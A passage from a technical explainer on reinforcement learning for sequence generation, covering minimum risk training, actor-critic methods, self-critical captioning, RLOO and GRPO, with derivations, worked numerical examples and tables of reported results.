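This is good evidence that the Chinese-English gain was partly real, since the two evaluators' totals were nearly the same and the margin was wide. But it covers only the language pair with by far the largest BLEU gains. Nobody made the same comparison for French or German, where an improvement of about 1.5 BLEU points might have been hard to notice.

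In an official human evaluation, Neubig's ensemble of four MRT models scored 48.25, compared with 47.50 for an ensemble of six cross-entropy models that used the length bonus. This is weak evidence about the effect of MRT, because the difference is small and the ensembles were not matched.

### Five losses on a stronger model

Edunov and colleagues asked whether expected risk was special or whether other sequence-level losses would do as well. They compared five on German-English translation, all borrowed from older work on structured prediction. Each one has the model generate a set of candidates and scores them with BLEU:

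- Sequence likelihood takes the candidate with the highest BLEU as the target and raises its probability relative to the others.
- Expected risk is the MRT objective.
- Max-margin compares the best candidate with the one the model currently scores highest. It requires a lead that grows with the difference in BLEU.
- Multi-margin requires such a lead over every candidate.
- Softmax-margin works like sequence likelihood, but gives bad candidates a handicap that the best one must overcome.

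Their supervised baseline was strong for its time. It used label smoothing, which keeps the model from becoming overconfident by giving a small share of the target probability to words other than the reference word.

| Training loss | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 32.23 | |
| Max-margin | 32.55 | 0.32 |
| Multi-margin | 32.59 | 0.36 |
| Sequence likelihood | 32.68 | 0.45 |
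| Softmax-margin | 32.71 | 0.48 |
| Expected risk | 32.84 | 0.61 |

All five gains are larger than the variation between training runs, but some of the differences between the losses are not. Generating candidates and comparing them by BLEU seems to have mattered more than the choice of loss.

Several practical choices mattered about as much. The scores in the table come from mixing each loss with word-level cross-entropy. In a smaller test with five candidates per sentence, expected risk alone raised BLEU by 0.24, and the mixture by 0.64. Starting from a model without label smoothing roughly halved the gain, perhaps because such a model spreads its probability over fewer alternatives. Generating the candidates once, before training, made processing 26 times faster but lost about 0.4 points, most of the gain.

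Edunov and colleagues got better results with candidates from beam search than with sampled ones at every candidate set size they tried. They also normalized probabilities by length, which amounts to raising each sentence's probability to the power of one divided by its number of words. For a 25-word sentence this exponent is 0.04, eight times Shen and colleagues' $\alpha$ but still far below one.

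On English-French translation, training with expected risk added 0.37 BLEU points to a model that scored 40.58, and 0.20 points to an improved version that scored 41.02. Shen and colleagues had gained 1.42 points on the same test set, starting from 29.88. As with MIXER, the gains shrank as the supervised models improved.

Their headline-generation experiments also show that a gain can depend closely on the chosen metric. Optimizing ROUGE-1, which counts single words, raised that score from 36.53 to 36.96 but lowered ROUGE-2 from 18.10 to 17.61.

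### Why adding the reference can hurt

Edunov and colleagues left the reference out of the candidate set because they found that including it can destabilize training. The model learned to give low probabilities to nearly everything, with a slightly higher one for the reference, and the candidates it generated got worse.

Training can reduce the measured risk while making every candidate less likely, because the weights $Q$ depend only on the ratios between the candidates' probabilities. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and the candidates are the reference, with probability $10^{-12}$, and a sampled translation, with probability $10^{-10}$. The reference then has about 1 percent of the weight. If training lowers these probabilities to $10^{-13}$ and $10^{-15}$ respectively, the reference has about 99 percent of the weight and the measured risk is close to its minimum. But the model is now less likely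 to produce either sentence, and the lost probability has moved to unscored outputs outside the candidate set.

When all candidates come from the model, this problem tends to correct itself, because bad outputs that gain probability soon appear among the samples and training lowers their probability again. But the reference is always in the set, no matter how improbable it is. Its perfect score raises the average, so ordinary samples score below it.

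Shen and colleagues included the reference among the candidates and still got large gains. Using 100 samples may have helped, because one perfect candidate changes the average of 100 others very little. It changes the average much more with 16 candidates, the number Edunov and colleagues normally used.

### The estimator does not maximize expected reward

It is tempting to treat MRT's objective as an approximation of the true risk that is noisy but correct on average. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, proved that it is not. Their counterexample has three possible outputs and one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5:

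| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

Raising $\theta$ makes the best output more probable, but it also makes the worst one more probable, and at an increasing rate. The expected reward is

$$R(\theta) = \theta + 0.5\,(1 - \theta - 2\theta^2) = 0.5 + 0.5\,\theta - \theta^2$$

Its derivative, $0.5 - 2\theta$, is zero at $\theta = 0.25$, which is the only maximum.

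Now suppose that MRT draws two samples at a time, with $\alpha = 1$. If both are the same output, all the weight is on that output whatever $\theta$ is, and the gradient is zero. That leaves three informative pairs. At $\theta = 0.25$ their probabilities and gradients are:

| Pair | Probability | Gradient of the weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.0625 | −0.889 |
| a and c | 0.3125 | +0.735 |
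| b and c | 0.1563 | −0.778 |

The probability-weighted average of these gradients is about +0.05, so MRT still pushes $\theta$ upward on average at the true optimum. The average gradient reaches zero only at about $\theta = 0.295$, and with a small enough learning rate, training converges there from any starting point above zero. The average of MRT's own objective peaks at a different value, near 0.32, because the gradient treats the samples as fixed even though changing $\theta$ also changes which pairs the model will draw.

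The proof shows that MRT lacks the guarantee that REINFORCE has, but MRT loses little reward in this example. The expected reward is 0.5625 at the optimum and about 0.5605 where MRT converges. Choshen and colleagues note that reparameterizing the model can put the parameter values at these two points arbitrarily far apart, but this doesn't change the expected reward at either point. Other examples might have larger losses.

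The bias also depends on $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero the weights become equal, and for $k$ samples with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and mean $\bar{r}$, the MRT update approaches

$$\frac{\alpha}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is REINFORCE with the average reward of the samples as its baseline. A baseline normally must not include the sample's own reward, but including it here only multiplies the average gradient by $1 - 1/k$. With $\alpha = 0.005$ instead of 1, the three-output example converges to 0.25 to at least four decimal places.

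Translation systems that use a small $\alpha$ are therefore closer to REINFORCE than the counterexample suggests. Shen and colleagues' version still differs from REINFORCE because it adds the reference, which the model did not sample. It also removes duplicates, so an output that the model produced 30 times out of 100 counts no more than one it produced once. Choshen and colleagues suggest that the extra weight on improbable outputs could speed up learning. Their simulations of how MRT changes a model's word probabilities gave results broadly similar to those for REINFORCE.

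### How much the bias matters in practice

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) accepted that the estimator is biased but replied that this had not hindered its success. They argued that the renormalization has much the same effect as subtracting a baseline, because it lets training lower the probability of below-average outputs.

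Their German-English experiments support this. Greedy decoding gave 33.49 BLEU before reinforcement learning and 33.84 after REINFORCE with one sample per sentence and no baseline. Subtracting a running average of past rewards raised the score to 34.20, and MRT with five samples, without the reference, reached 34.52. MRT also did best when they adapted a model to a new domain, where the gains were much larger. Its lead may come from the extra samples, since it scored five outputs per sentence and the other methods scored only one. Needing more scores would be a drawback if people had to provide them.

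MRT is still used, though rarely for large language models. Phan, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation*, used it with sentence-level BLEU to train a seven-billion-parameter model to convert reports of power cuts into a standard format. Accuracy rose from 16 to 69 percent. But they compared the result only with the original model, so ordinary supervised training on the same 1,000 examples might have produced much of the gain.

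In *COMO*, Lyu and Ke (2026) applied MRT to a system that reads drawings of molecules. They sampled 32 candidates per image with $\alpha = 1$, so MRT does not always need the small exponent that was critical for Shen and colleagues. Like Edunov and colleagues, they got better results by mixing MRT with supervised training than by running MRT alone after supervised training. On the benchmark with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 71.0 to 89.1 percent. Supervised training on the same additional molecules reached only 72.6 percent, and Lyu and Ke concluded that the improvement came from MRT, not the extra data. But the supervised model was trained on clean computer drawings of those molecules, while MRT used the original images from real documents, so some of the difference may come from the images.

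## Actor-critic training

REINFORCE and MRT apply one score to every word of a sentence, so a single sample can't show which words raised or lowered the score. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", translations with "killed" score higher on average than translations with "kill", but it takes many samples to detect the difference.

Actor-critic training pairs the model that writes the text, called the actor, with a second network, called the critic. The critic predicts how much reward each possible next word will lead to. Bahdanau and colleagues applied this approach to translation in 2016.

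### The value of a word

The value of a partial output, $V(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, is the average reward the model receives from that point on if it finishes the output by sampling. The value of a candidate next word $a$, $Q(a;\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, is the average reward from that point on if the model writes $a$ next and then continues by sampling. The value of the partial output is therefore the average of the values of all candidate next words, weighted by their probabilities.

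Suppose the model has written "police" and will next write either "killed" or "kill", after which it always finishes with "the gunman". If the only reward is the smoothed BLEU of the finished sentence, "killed" has a value of 1 and "kill" a value of 0.5. If the model chooses "killed" with probability 0.2 and "kill" with probability 0.8, the value of "police" is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The gradient of the expected reward can be written in terms of these values:

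$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a} \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(a \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)\; Q(a;\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right]$$

The inner sum covers every word in the vocabulary, so an update can make "killed" more probable even when the model sampled "kill". REINFORCE uses only the sampled word, and it uses the reward from that one sample instead of the word's value.

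With a softmax output, the inner sum changes the score of word $a$ by $p(a)\,(Q(a) - V)$. For "killed" this is 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.08, whichever verb the model samples. REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.6 would change it by +0.02 when the model samples "kill", which has probability 0.8, and by +0.32 when it samples "killed". The average is also +0.08, but the individual updates differ by a factor of 16. In a real sentence the remaining words also vary, which adds more noise.

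The critic only estimates the true values, and its errors can bias the gradient. REINFORCE is safer because a poor baseline only adds noise. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore also tested a hybrid, REINFORCE with the critic's predictions as the baseline.

### A critic that sees the reference

The critic is a recurrent network much like the actor. It takes the reference translation as input, processes the actor's output word by word, and predicts a value for every possible next word. Only the critic receives the reference, which is legitimate because the critic is not used after training. Having the reference makes the critic's task much easier, since BLEU depends on it.

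In one example, the reference is "and there's one I want to talk about", and the actor had generated "one of them i want to". The critic gave its highest value, 3.7, to "talk", followed by "you" at 2.4. (Values can exceed 1 because Bahdanau and colleagues multiplied BLEU by the reference length.) The actor sampled "tell", which was not among the critic's top three words. "Tell" is a good translation of the German verb, *erzählen*, but the critic predicts BLEU against a single reference, so it favors words that match that reference.

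### A reward after every word

Bahdanau and colleagues computed BLEU for each partial output and rewarded each word with the change it caused in the score, because a single reward at the end of the sentence would give the critic little to learn from. The table shows these rewards for the two translations above, using the smoothed BLEU introduced earlier, which differs slightly from their version.

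| Word | BLEU so far | Reward | Word | BLEU so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| police | 0.050 | 0.050 | police | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| kill | 0.260 | 0.210 | killed | 0.368 | 0.318 |
| the | 0.414 | 0.154 | the | 0.717 | 0.349 |
| gunman | 0.500 | 0.086 | gunman | 1.000 | 0.283 |

The rewards in each column add up to the final score, so this change doesn't alter which policy is best. But the rewards don't solve the credit problem on their own. The wrong word "kill" still earns a positive reward, because a longer output has a smaller brevity penalty. Its reward is only 0.108 lower than the reward for "killed", although it lowers the final score by 0.5. The rest of the loss comes at "the" and "gunman", which are correct but no longer complete longer matches. A word's value includes these later losses, so the algorithm still needs the critic to estimate it.

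### Keeping the critic usable

The obvious way to train the critic is to compare its prediction with the rewards that actually followed, known as the Monte Carlo method. These depend on every word sampled later, so they are noisy, especially early in a long sentence. Temporal-difference learning uses the next reward plus the critic's own prediction for what comes after it:

$$q_t = r_t + \sum_a p'(a \mid y_1, \dots, y_t, x)\; Q'(a;\, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

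Here $r_t$ is the reward for word $t$, and $p'$ and $Q'$ are slowly updated copies of the actor and critic. In the example, the reward for "kill" is 0.210, and an accurate critic would predict another 0.240 for the rest of the sentence, so the target for "kill" is 0.450.

The critic's predictions appear in its own training targets, so without a slow copy, each update to the critic would immediately change its targets. The target critic $Q'$ is a copy that moves only a small fraction of the way toward the current critic after each update. The delayed actor $p'$ follows the current actor in the same way and also generates the training samples, since the actor learns from the critic while the critic learns from the actor's outputs.

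The actor almost never samples most of the roughly 23,000 English words in the vocabulary, so the critic's predictions for them are rarely corrected. The actor's update sums over all words, so if the critic gives a rare word a very high value, the update makes that word more probable. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore penalized the squared distance between each word's predicted value and the mean over the vocabulary.

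They also pretrained both networks. They first trained the actor with cross-entropy, as in MIXER, and then trained the critic on the fixed actor's outputs, because a randomly initialized critic would give the actor misleading training signals.

To see which techniques mattered, they removed them one at a time on German-English translation and recorded the best BLEU within ten epochs.

| Version | Training BLEU | Validation BLEU |
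|---|---|---|
| Complete algorithm | 33.73 | 23.16 |
| Without delayed actor | 32.90 | 22.88 |
| Without per-word rewards | 32.74 | 22.61 |
| Without penalty on values | 27.41 | 20.55 |
| Without temporal-difference targets | 23.20 | 16.36 |
| Without slow target critic | 9.59 | 8.14 |

The target critic and temporal-difference targets were essential, and the penalty improved the score by 2.6 points. The delayed actor and per-word rewards helped only modestly. Some versions were still improving after ten epochs, so the smaller differences might have changed with longer training.

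### What it achieved

Bahdanau and colleagues first tested actor-critic training on an artificial spelling task, in which models learned to restore English text after 30 or 50 percent of its characters had been replaced at random. Actor-critic training lowered the character error rate in all four settings. The smallest drop was from 17.8 to 17.2 percent, and the largest was from 40.9 to 37.0 percent. Actor-critic training also beat REINFORCE with the critic baseline in three settings and performed about the same in the fourth.

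The table gives the BLEU scores for translation. The German-English experiments used the same data as MIXER, with two different networks to encode the German sentence. For English-French, which had over 12 million sentence pairs, both reward-based methods also included a cross-entropy term.

| Task and decoding | Cross-entropy | REINFORCE | REINFORCE, critic baseline | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
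| German-English, convolutional reader, greedy | 19.33 | 20.92 | 22.24 | 21.66 |
| Same, beam search | 21.46 | 21.35 | 22.58 | 22.45 |
| German-English, recurrent reader, greedy | 25.82 | | 27.42 | 27.27 |
| Same, beam search | 27.56 | | 27.75 | 27.75 |
| English-French, greedy | 29.33 | | 29.83 | 30.85 |
| Same, beam search | 30.71 | | 30.37 | 31.13 |

The REINFORCE column comes from the run that matched MIXER's score without a gradual schedule. That run used MIXER's linear baseline and gained 1.6 points, while MIXER had gained 3.0 starting from a weaker supervised model. Actor-critic training gained 2.3 points, also less than MIXER, but its final score was higher than MIXER's.

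Beam search again shrank the differences. On English-French, the actor-critic gain fell from 1.5 points with greedy decoding to 0.4 with beam search. MRT gained more on the same task, but it started from a weaker model and used 100 samples per sentence, whereas Bahdanau and colleagues used one.

### When the noisier method wins

On German-English translation, actor-critic training did not beat REINFORCE with the critic as baseline, even though its gradient is less noisy. With the convolutional reader and greedy decoding, REINFORCE was ahead by 0.6 points. This suggests that the critic's main benefit is not a less noisy gradient.

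In the learning curves, methods that trained on sampled outputs improved more on the validation data than cross-entropy did, but they improved more slowly on the training data or got worse. The effect was strongest for REINFORCE without a critic. Actor-critic training fit the training data much better, and only it and cross-entropy training clearly overfitted.

Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that sampling acts as regularization, keeping the model from memorizing its training set. Cross-entropy training uses the same 153,000 reference translations in every epoch, while sampling produces new prefixes each time. On a data set this small, a method can therefore raise the test score by varying the training data, apart from how well it optimizes BLEU. A supervised model with stronger regularization might have achieved some of the same gain, but Bahdanau and colleagues did not report that comparison.

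Regularization can't explain all of the gains from actor-critic training. The spelling task had so much data that no example appeared twice, and actor-critic training still helped. With greedy decoding, it also beat the hybrid by one point on English-French, where memorization should matter less. These results are better evidence that the critic helps than the German-English scores are.

### Why the actor stops learning

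The actor's probabilities tended to collapse onto a single word at each step, a form of what later work calls peakiness. The objective encourages this, because the expected reward is highest when the best word has all the probability. If the probabilities collapse too early onto a word whose value the critic overestimates, or one that only seemed best at that point in training, the actor has trouble shifting to a better word.

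Suppose the probability of "killed" has fallen from 0.2 to 0.001. The word's value is still twice that of "kill", but the gradient for its score is now 0.001 × (1 − 0.5005), or about 0.0005, compared with 0.08 before. Even a perfect critic cannot prevent this, because the gradient is multiplied by the word's probability.

The cross-entropy gradient has no such factor. It pushes up the score of a reference word by one minus the word's probability, or 0.999 here. Bahdanau and colleagues added this gradient with a weight of 0.1, so it would push "killed" up about 200 times as hard as the reward does. This lowered the error rate in all four spelling settings. On German-English with the recurrent reader, it raised the actor-critic score by 0.2 points with greedy decoding and by 0.8 with beam search. The gain may have been larger with beam search because the term kept some probability on alternative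 words. When one word has nearly all the probability, beam search has few plausible alternatives to compare.

### Critics in later language models

Critics became standard in early RLHF, which mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the usual critic as a copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of word probabilities.

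DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source community largely abandoned critics after that, citing memory use, complexity and unreliable predictions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that research had not established how best to train a critic from a language model.

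Bahdanau and colleagues had already met some of the problems behind these failures. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traced a collapse in answer length to initializing the critic from the reward model, which has a different task. To address this, it pretrained the critic on the outputs of a fixed policy, as Bahdanau and colleagues had done in 2016, and *VAPO* (2025) did the same. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that critics predicted values outside the possible range of rewards, and stabilized training by bounding the predictions.

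Venkatraman and colleagues also brought back the critic that sees the answer, giving it either the reference answer or other sampled answers with their rewards. It beat an ordinary critic in all four of their experiments and the group average in the three where they tested one. The largest improvement over an ordinary critic was on Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid without the solution nearly amounts to solving it. The critics needed extra hardware, however, so the comparison with the group average did not use the same amount of computing. Venkatraman and colleagues credited research on robot control for the idea, although Bahdanau and colleagues had already used it for text. Qi and colleagues also found that giving the critic the answer sped up learning, but it led to earlier overfitting on a small set of 1,460 problems.

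In the 2016 experiments, temporal-difference targets, which include the critic's own predictions, were essential for translation. Qi and colleagues, working on mathematical problems, got more stable training when the critic learned from the final reward instead. This may be because answers to such problems can run to thousands of words, so errors in the critic's predictions have far more steps over which to build up.

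Making a critic larger does not necessarily make it more accurate. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained conventional critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model, and the critics' errors barely changed with size. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a number were more accurate and improved with size. Training with these critics raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 51.9 percent, compared with 50.4 percent for a conventional critic and 50.2 percent for GRPO. The gain was small and required about twice the computation of standard PPO.

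Critics have also returned to large-scale training. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) used one to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Like Bahdanau and colleagues, they attributed instability to the actor and critic depending on each other, but they handled it by updating the critic twice as often as the actor. A smaller model trained with their method solved 29.8 percent of the tasks in a software engineering benchmark, compared with 27.0 percent when trained with an improved version of GRPO.

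Most of these critics supply only a baseline or adjust a signal that still depends on the final reward. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) instead let the critic's prediction replace the final reward in some updates, so the model did not have to finish every answer. They did this only on problems where the critic's recent error had been small, because learning stalled without that check. Their method exceeded GRPO's best score on olympiad proofs with 2.5 times less computation to generate text.

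Whether a critic is worth using depends partly on how many samples each update uses. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few samples, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. On command-line tasks, PPO with 128 samples per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the compute. With 2,048 samples, their scores were level and GRPO used less compute, though each of these settings had only one training run. More samples average out the noise in GRPO's gradient but cannot remove the bias from a critic's errors.

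## Baselines computed from the model's own outputs

MIXER and actor-critic training both predict the reward, so they have to train a predictor alongside the model. It is simpler to have the model generate another text for the same input and use that text's actual reward as the baseline. Rennie and colleagues introduced this approach for image captioning in 2016 and called it self-critical sequence training.

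### Comparing a sample with the greedy caption

For each training image, the model samples one caption, $y^s$, and produces another, $\hat{y}$, by greedy decoding. A program computes the CIDEr score of both. The estimated gradient of the expected reward is

$$\big(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^s \mid x)$$

Suppose the greedy caption scores 1.10. A sampled caption that scores 1.30 gets a weight of +0.20, and training makes all its words more probable. One that scores 0.70 gets a weight of −0.40, and its words become less probable. The greedy caption affects the update only through its score.

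The greedy score is a valid baseline because it doesn't depend on which caption the model sampled. It requires no regression or critic. The model only has to generate one more caption per image, and no gradient has to pass through that caption.

The greedy caption is also what the system would output if training stopped at that point, so a sampled caption becomes more probable only if it scores higher than the current output. Like any valid baseline, the greedy score affects only the noise in the gradient estimates, so on average self-critical training still maximizes the expected score of sampled captions. Rennie and colleagues therefore overstate the connection when they argue that this baseline forces the model to improve under the decoding method used at test time.

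A rough calculation shows when the greedy score is a good choice. If the gradient of the log-probability is about equally large for every caption, the noise is proportional to

$$\text{Var}(r) + \big(b - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)^2$$

The best baseline is then the average reward, and greedy captions usually score above that average. Rennie and colleagues found that gradients computed with the greedy baseline were much noisier than those computed with a learned baseline in the first epoch, when most samples scored far below the greedy caption. After that, they were generally less noisy.

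### Results on COCO

Rennie and colleagues trained on 113,287 COCO images and tested on 5,000 others. All models started with supervised training that included some scheduled sampling. The table gives CIDEr scores, which researchers usually multiply by 100 and which can exceed 100. The simple network encodes the whole image as one vector, while the attention network can focus on different regions for each word.

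| Training | Simple network | Attention network (mean of four runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.9 | |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 101.9 | 110.4 |
| REINFORCE with MIXER's learned baseline | 104.9 | 113.2 |
| Self-critical training | 106.3 | 113.8 |

On the simple network, REINFORCE gained 11 points without a baseline. The learned baseline added 3 points, and replacing it with the greedy score added another 1.4. On the attention network, the greedy score beat the learned baseline by only 0.6 points, and the standard deviations between runs were 0.2 to 0.3. So most of the improvement over cross-entropy came from optimizing CIDEr on sampled captions, and self-critical training's main advantage over MIXER was its simplicity.

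Beam search raised the simple cross-entropy model's score from 90.9 to 94.0 but left the self-critical model's at 106.3. The self-critical model still led by more than 12 points, whereas in translation beam search had erased much of MIXER's lead. On the official COCO test server, an ensemble of four self-critical models scored 114.7, up from the previous best of 104.9.

Rennie and colleagues also trained the simple network on each of four metrics in turn. The metric METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word. The first row of the table gives the cross-entropy model's scores, and the other rows show how much each kind of training changed them.

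| Training objective | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (score) | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr (change) | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU (change) | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L (change) | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR (change) | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric rose most when it was the training objective. Training on CIDEr also produced 65 to 78 percent of the gains achieved by training directly on each of the other three. Training on METEOR pushed the other three below their cross-entropy scores. Combining several metrics gave no better overall result than CIDEr alone, and CIDEr became the usual reward for captioning. Models trained on CIDEr could still leave captions unfinished, so Rennie and colleagues had to count the end-of-sentence marker as a word.

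Self-critical training gives every word of a caption the same weight, so it doesn't address the credit assignment problem. In *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning* (2019), Gao, Wang and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each word by having the model complete the caption greedily from just before the word and from just after it, then taking the difference between the two scores. This raised CIDEr to 115.1, compared with 112.7 for ordinary self-critical training and 102.1 for cross-entropy. Averaging five sampled completions in place of each greedy one gave 115.4. Rennie and colleagues had found no significant gain from a similar per-word baseline, so the benefit may depend on the details. Estimating a weight for each word also takes many more completions per caption.

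### Comparing each sample with the others

The average reward can also be estimated directly, by sampling several outputs for the same input. Each output's baseline is then the average reward of the others. For $K$ samples with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the weight on sample $i$, called its advantage, is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose three captions of one image have rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Each caption's baseline is the average reward of the other two. The worst caption's baseline is 0.65, so its advantage is 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.45. The middle caption's advantage is 0.4 − 0.55 = −0.15, and the best caption's is 0.9 − 0.30 = +0.60. The advantages always add up to zero, so training makes some captions more likely only by making others less likely.

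A leave-one-out baseline for a sampled caption is computed from the rewards of the other samples. It doesn't bias the gradient, because the model draws the samples independently and a caption's own reward never enters its baseline. *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives* (Mnih and Rezende, 2016) made this argument for models with hidden random variables, not for text generation. Its method computed a separate baseline for each sample from the others, with no additional parameters to learn.

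Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, applied the idea to the traveling salesman problem, in which a model must output a short route through a set of points. They needed less data to reach the same performance. Drawing several samples for the same input also saves some computation, because the network has to read the input only once.

*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) brought the leave-one-out baseline to captioning and compared it with the greedy baseline on four networks. Both methods sampled five captions per image, so they differed only in the baseline. The table gives CIDEr scores with beam search.

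| Network | Greedy baseline | Average of the other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 104.5 | 105.3 |
| Rennie and colleagues' attention network | 117.4 | 119.5 |
| Attention over detected objects | 122.7 | 123.9 |
| Transformer | 126.6 | 129.6 |

With longer training and larger batches, the object-based network averaged 127.9 over five runs with the new baseline and 127.3 with the greedy one. The new baseline scored higher in all five runs, but the other metrics barely changed. The longer schedule helped more than the new baseline did, adding 4.5 points to the greedy version in the run that Luo reports for both schedules.

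Luo also found that the leave-one-out gradients had lower variance throughout training. However, using a single additional sample as the baseline gave a lower CIDEr than using the greedy caption, 122.1 against 122.7. The rough calculation above can explain both results. Because an average of $K-1$ rewards is noisy, it multiplies the variance term by $K/(K-1)$, which is 2 with one other sample and 1.25 with four. The greedy baseline instead adds the squared gap between the greedy score and the average reward. It is better than one other sample if the gap is smaller than one standard deviation of the rewards, and worse than four others if the gap exceeds half a standard deviation.

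Luo's results also suggest that tying the baseline to test-time decoding has no special benefit, because a baseline without that tie, the average reward of the other samples, did better.

### RLOO

Ahmadian and colleagues applied the same estimator to RLHF in 2024 under the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), crediting Kool and colleagues. The advantage formula is identical to Luo's, but the reward is the score of a reward model trained on human comparisons, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training starts from a pretrained language model with about seven billion parameters.

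The table compares RLOO with PPO on summaries of online posts and on dialogue. It shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's output to a reference text from the data.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
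| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO beat PPO in every column, even though it uses no critic and doesn't limit the size of updates. But PPO's dialogue answers with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. That PPO run may have gone wrong, so the 32-point gap probably overstates RLOO's advantage. The comparison between RLOO and the running average is more informative about baselines, although RLOO also had more samples per prompt. No people judged the outputs.

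### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a simplification of PPO, with the average reward of a group of outputs taking the place of the critic. For a group of $G$ answers to the same question, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The mean here includes the answer's own reward but, as in MRT with a small $\alpha$, this only rescales the update, and a slightly higher learning rate cancels the factor. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in two lines that each difference from the mean is $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out advantage. In the example with rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the differences are −0.3, −0.1 and +0.4, which are two thirds of the leave-one-out values.

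Up to that constant, then, GRPO's baseline is the one Luo used for captions. GRPO adds four things to it:

- It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example this is 0.294, and the advantages become −1.02, −0.34 and +1.36.
- It borrows clipping from PPO, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value when the model generated the answers.
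- It averages over the tokens of each answer, whereas REINFORCE adds them up. A token in a 1,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the weight of one in a 100-token answer with the same advantage.
- It puts the KL penalty directly in the loss. RLOO subtracts the penalty from the reward, so it also affects the advantages.

Clipping had no effect in the original experiment. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and made only one update before sampling again, so the probabilities had not yet changed when that update was computed. The trained seven-billion-parameter model solved 88.2 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 51.7 percent of those in MATH, a harder set.

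### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Subtracting a baseline does not change the objective, but dividing by the standard deviation does. In GRPO, rewards of 0.52, 0.54 and 0.59 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, although the differences between them are a tenth as large. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two samples, the division discards everything except which reward was higher.

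The effect is easiest to analyze when a program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a question. Leave-one-out training maximizes the average of $p$ over all questions. With large groups, GRPO instead maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. This function is steepest where $p$ is near 0 or 1, so a small improvement on a question the model solves 5 percent of the time counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time.

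Whether that is desirable depends on the goal. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO made progress on the hardest questions, while the version without the division stalled. But the division also gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right, where it has little left to learn.

Under either version, the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. With eight answers and a success rate of 5 percent, this happens 66 percent of the time. Bay and Yearick calculated that it would happen in 44 percent of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, discards such groups. Ties were less of a concern in captioning because CIDEr rarely gives different captions exactly the same score.

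### Current practice

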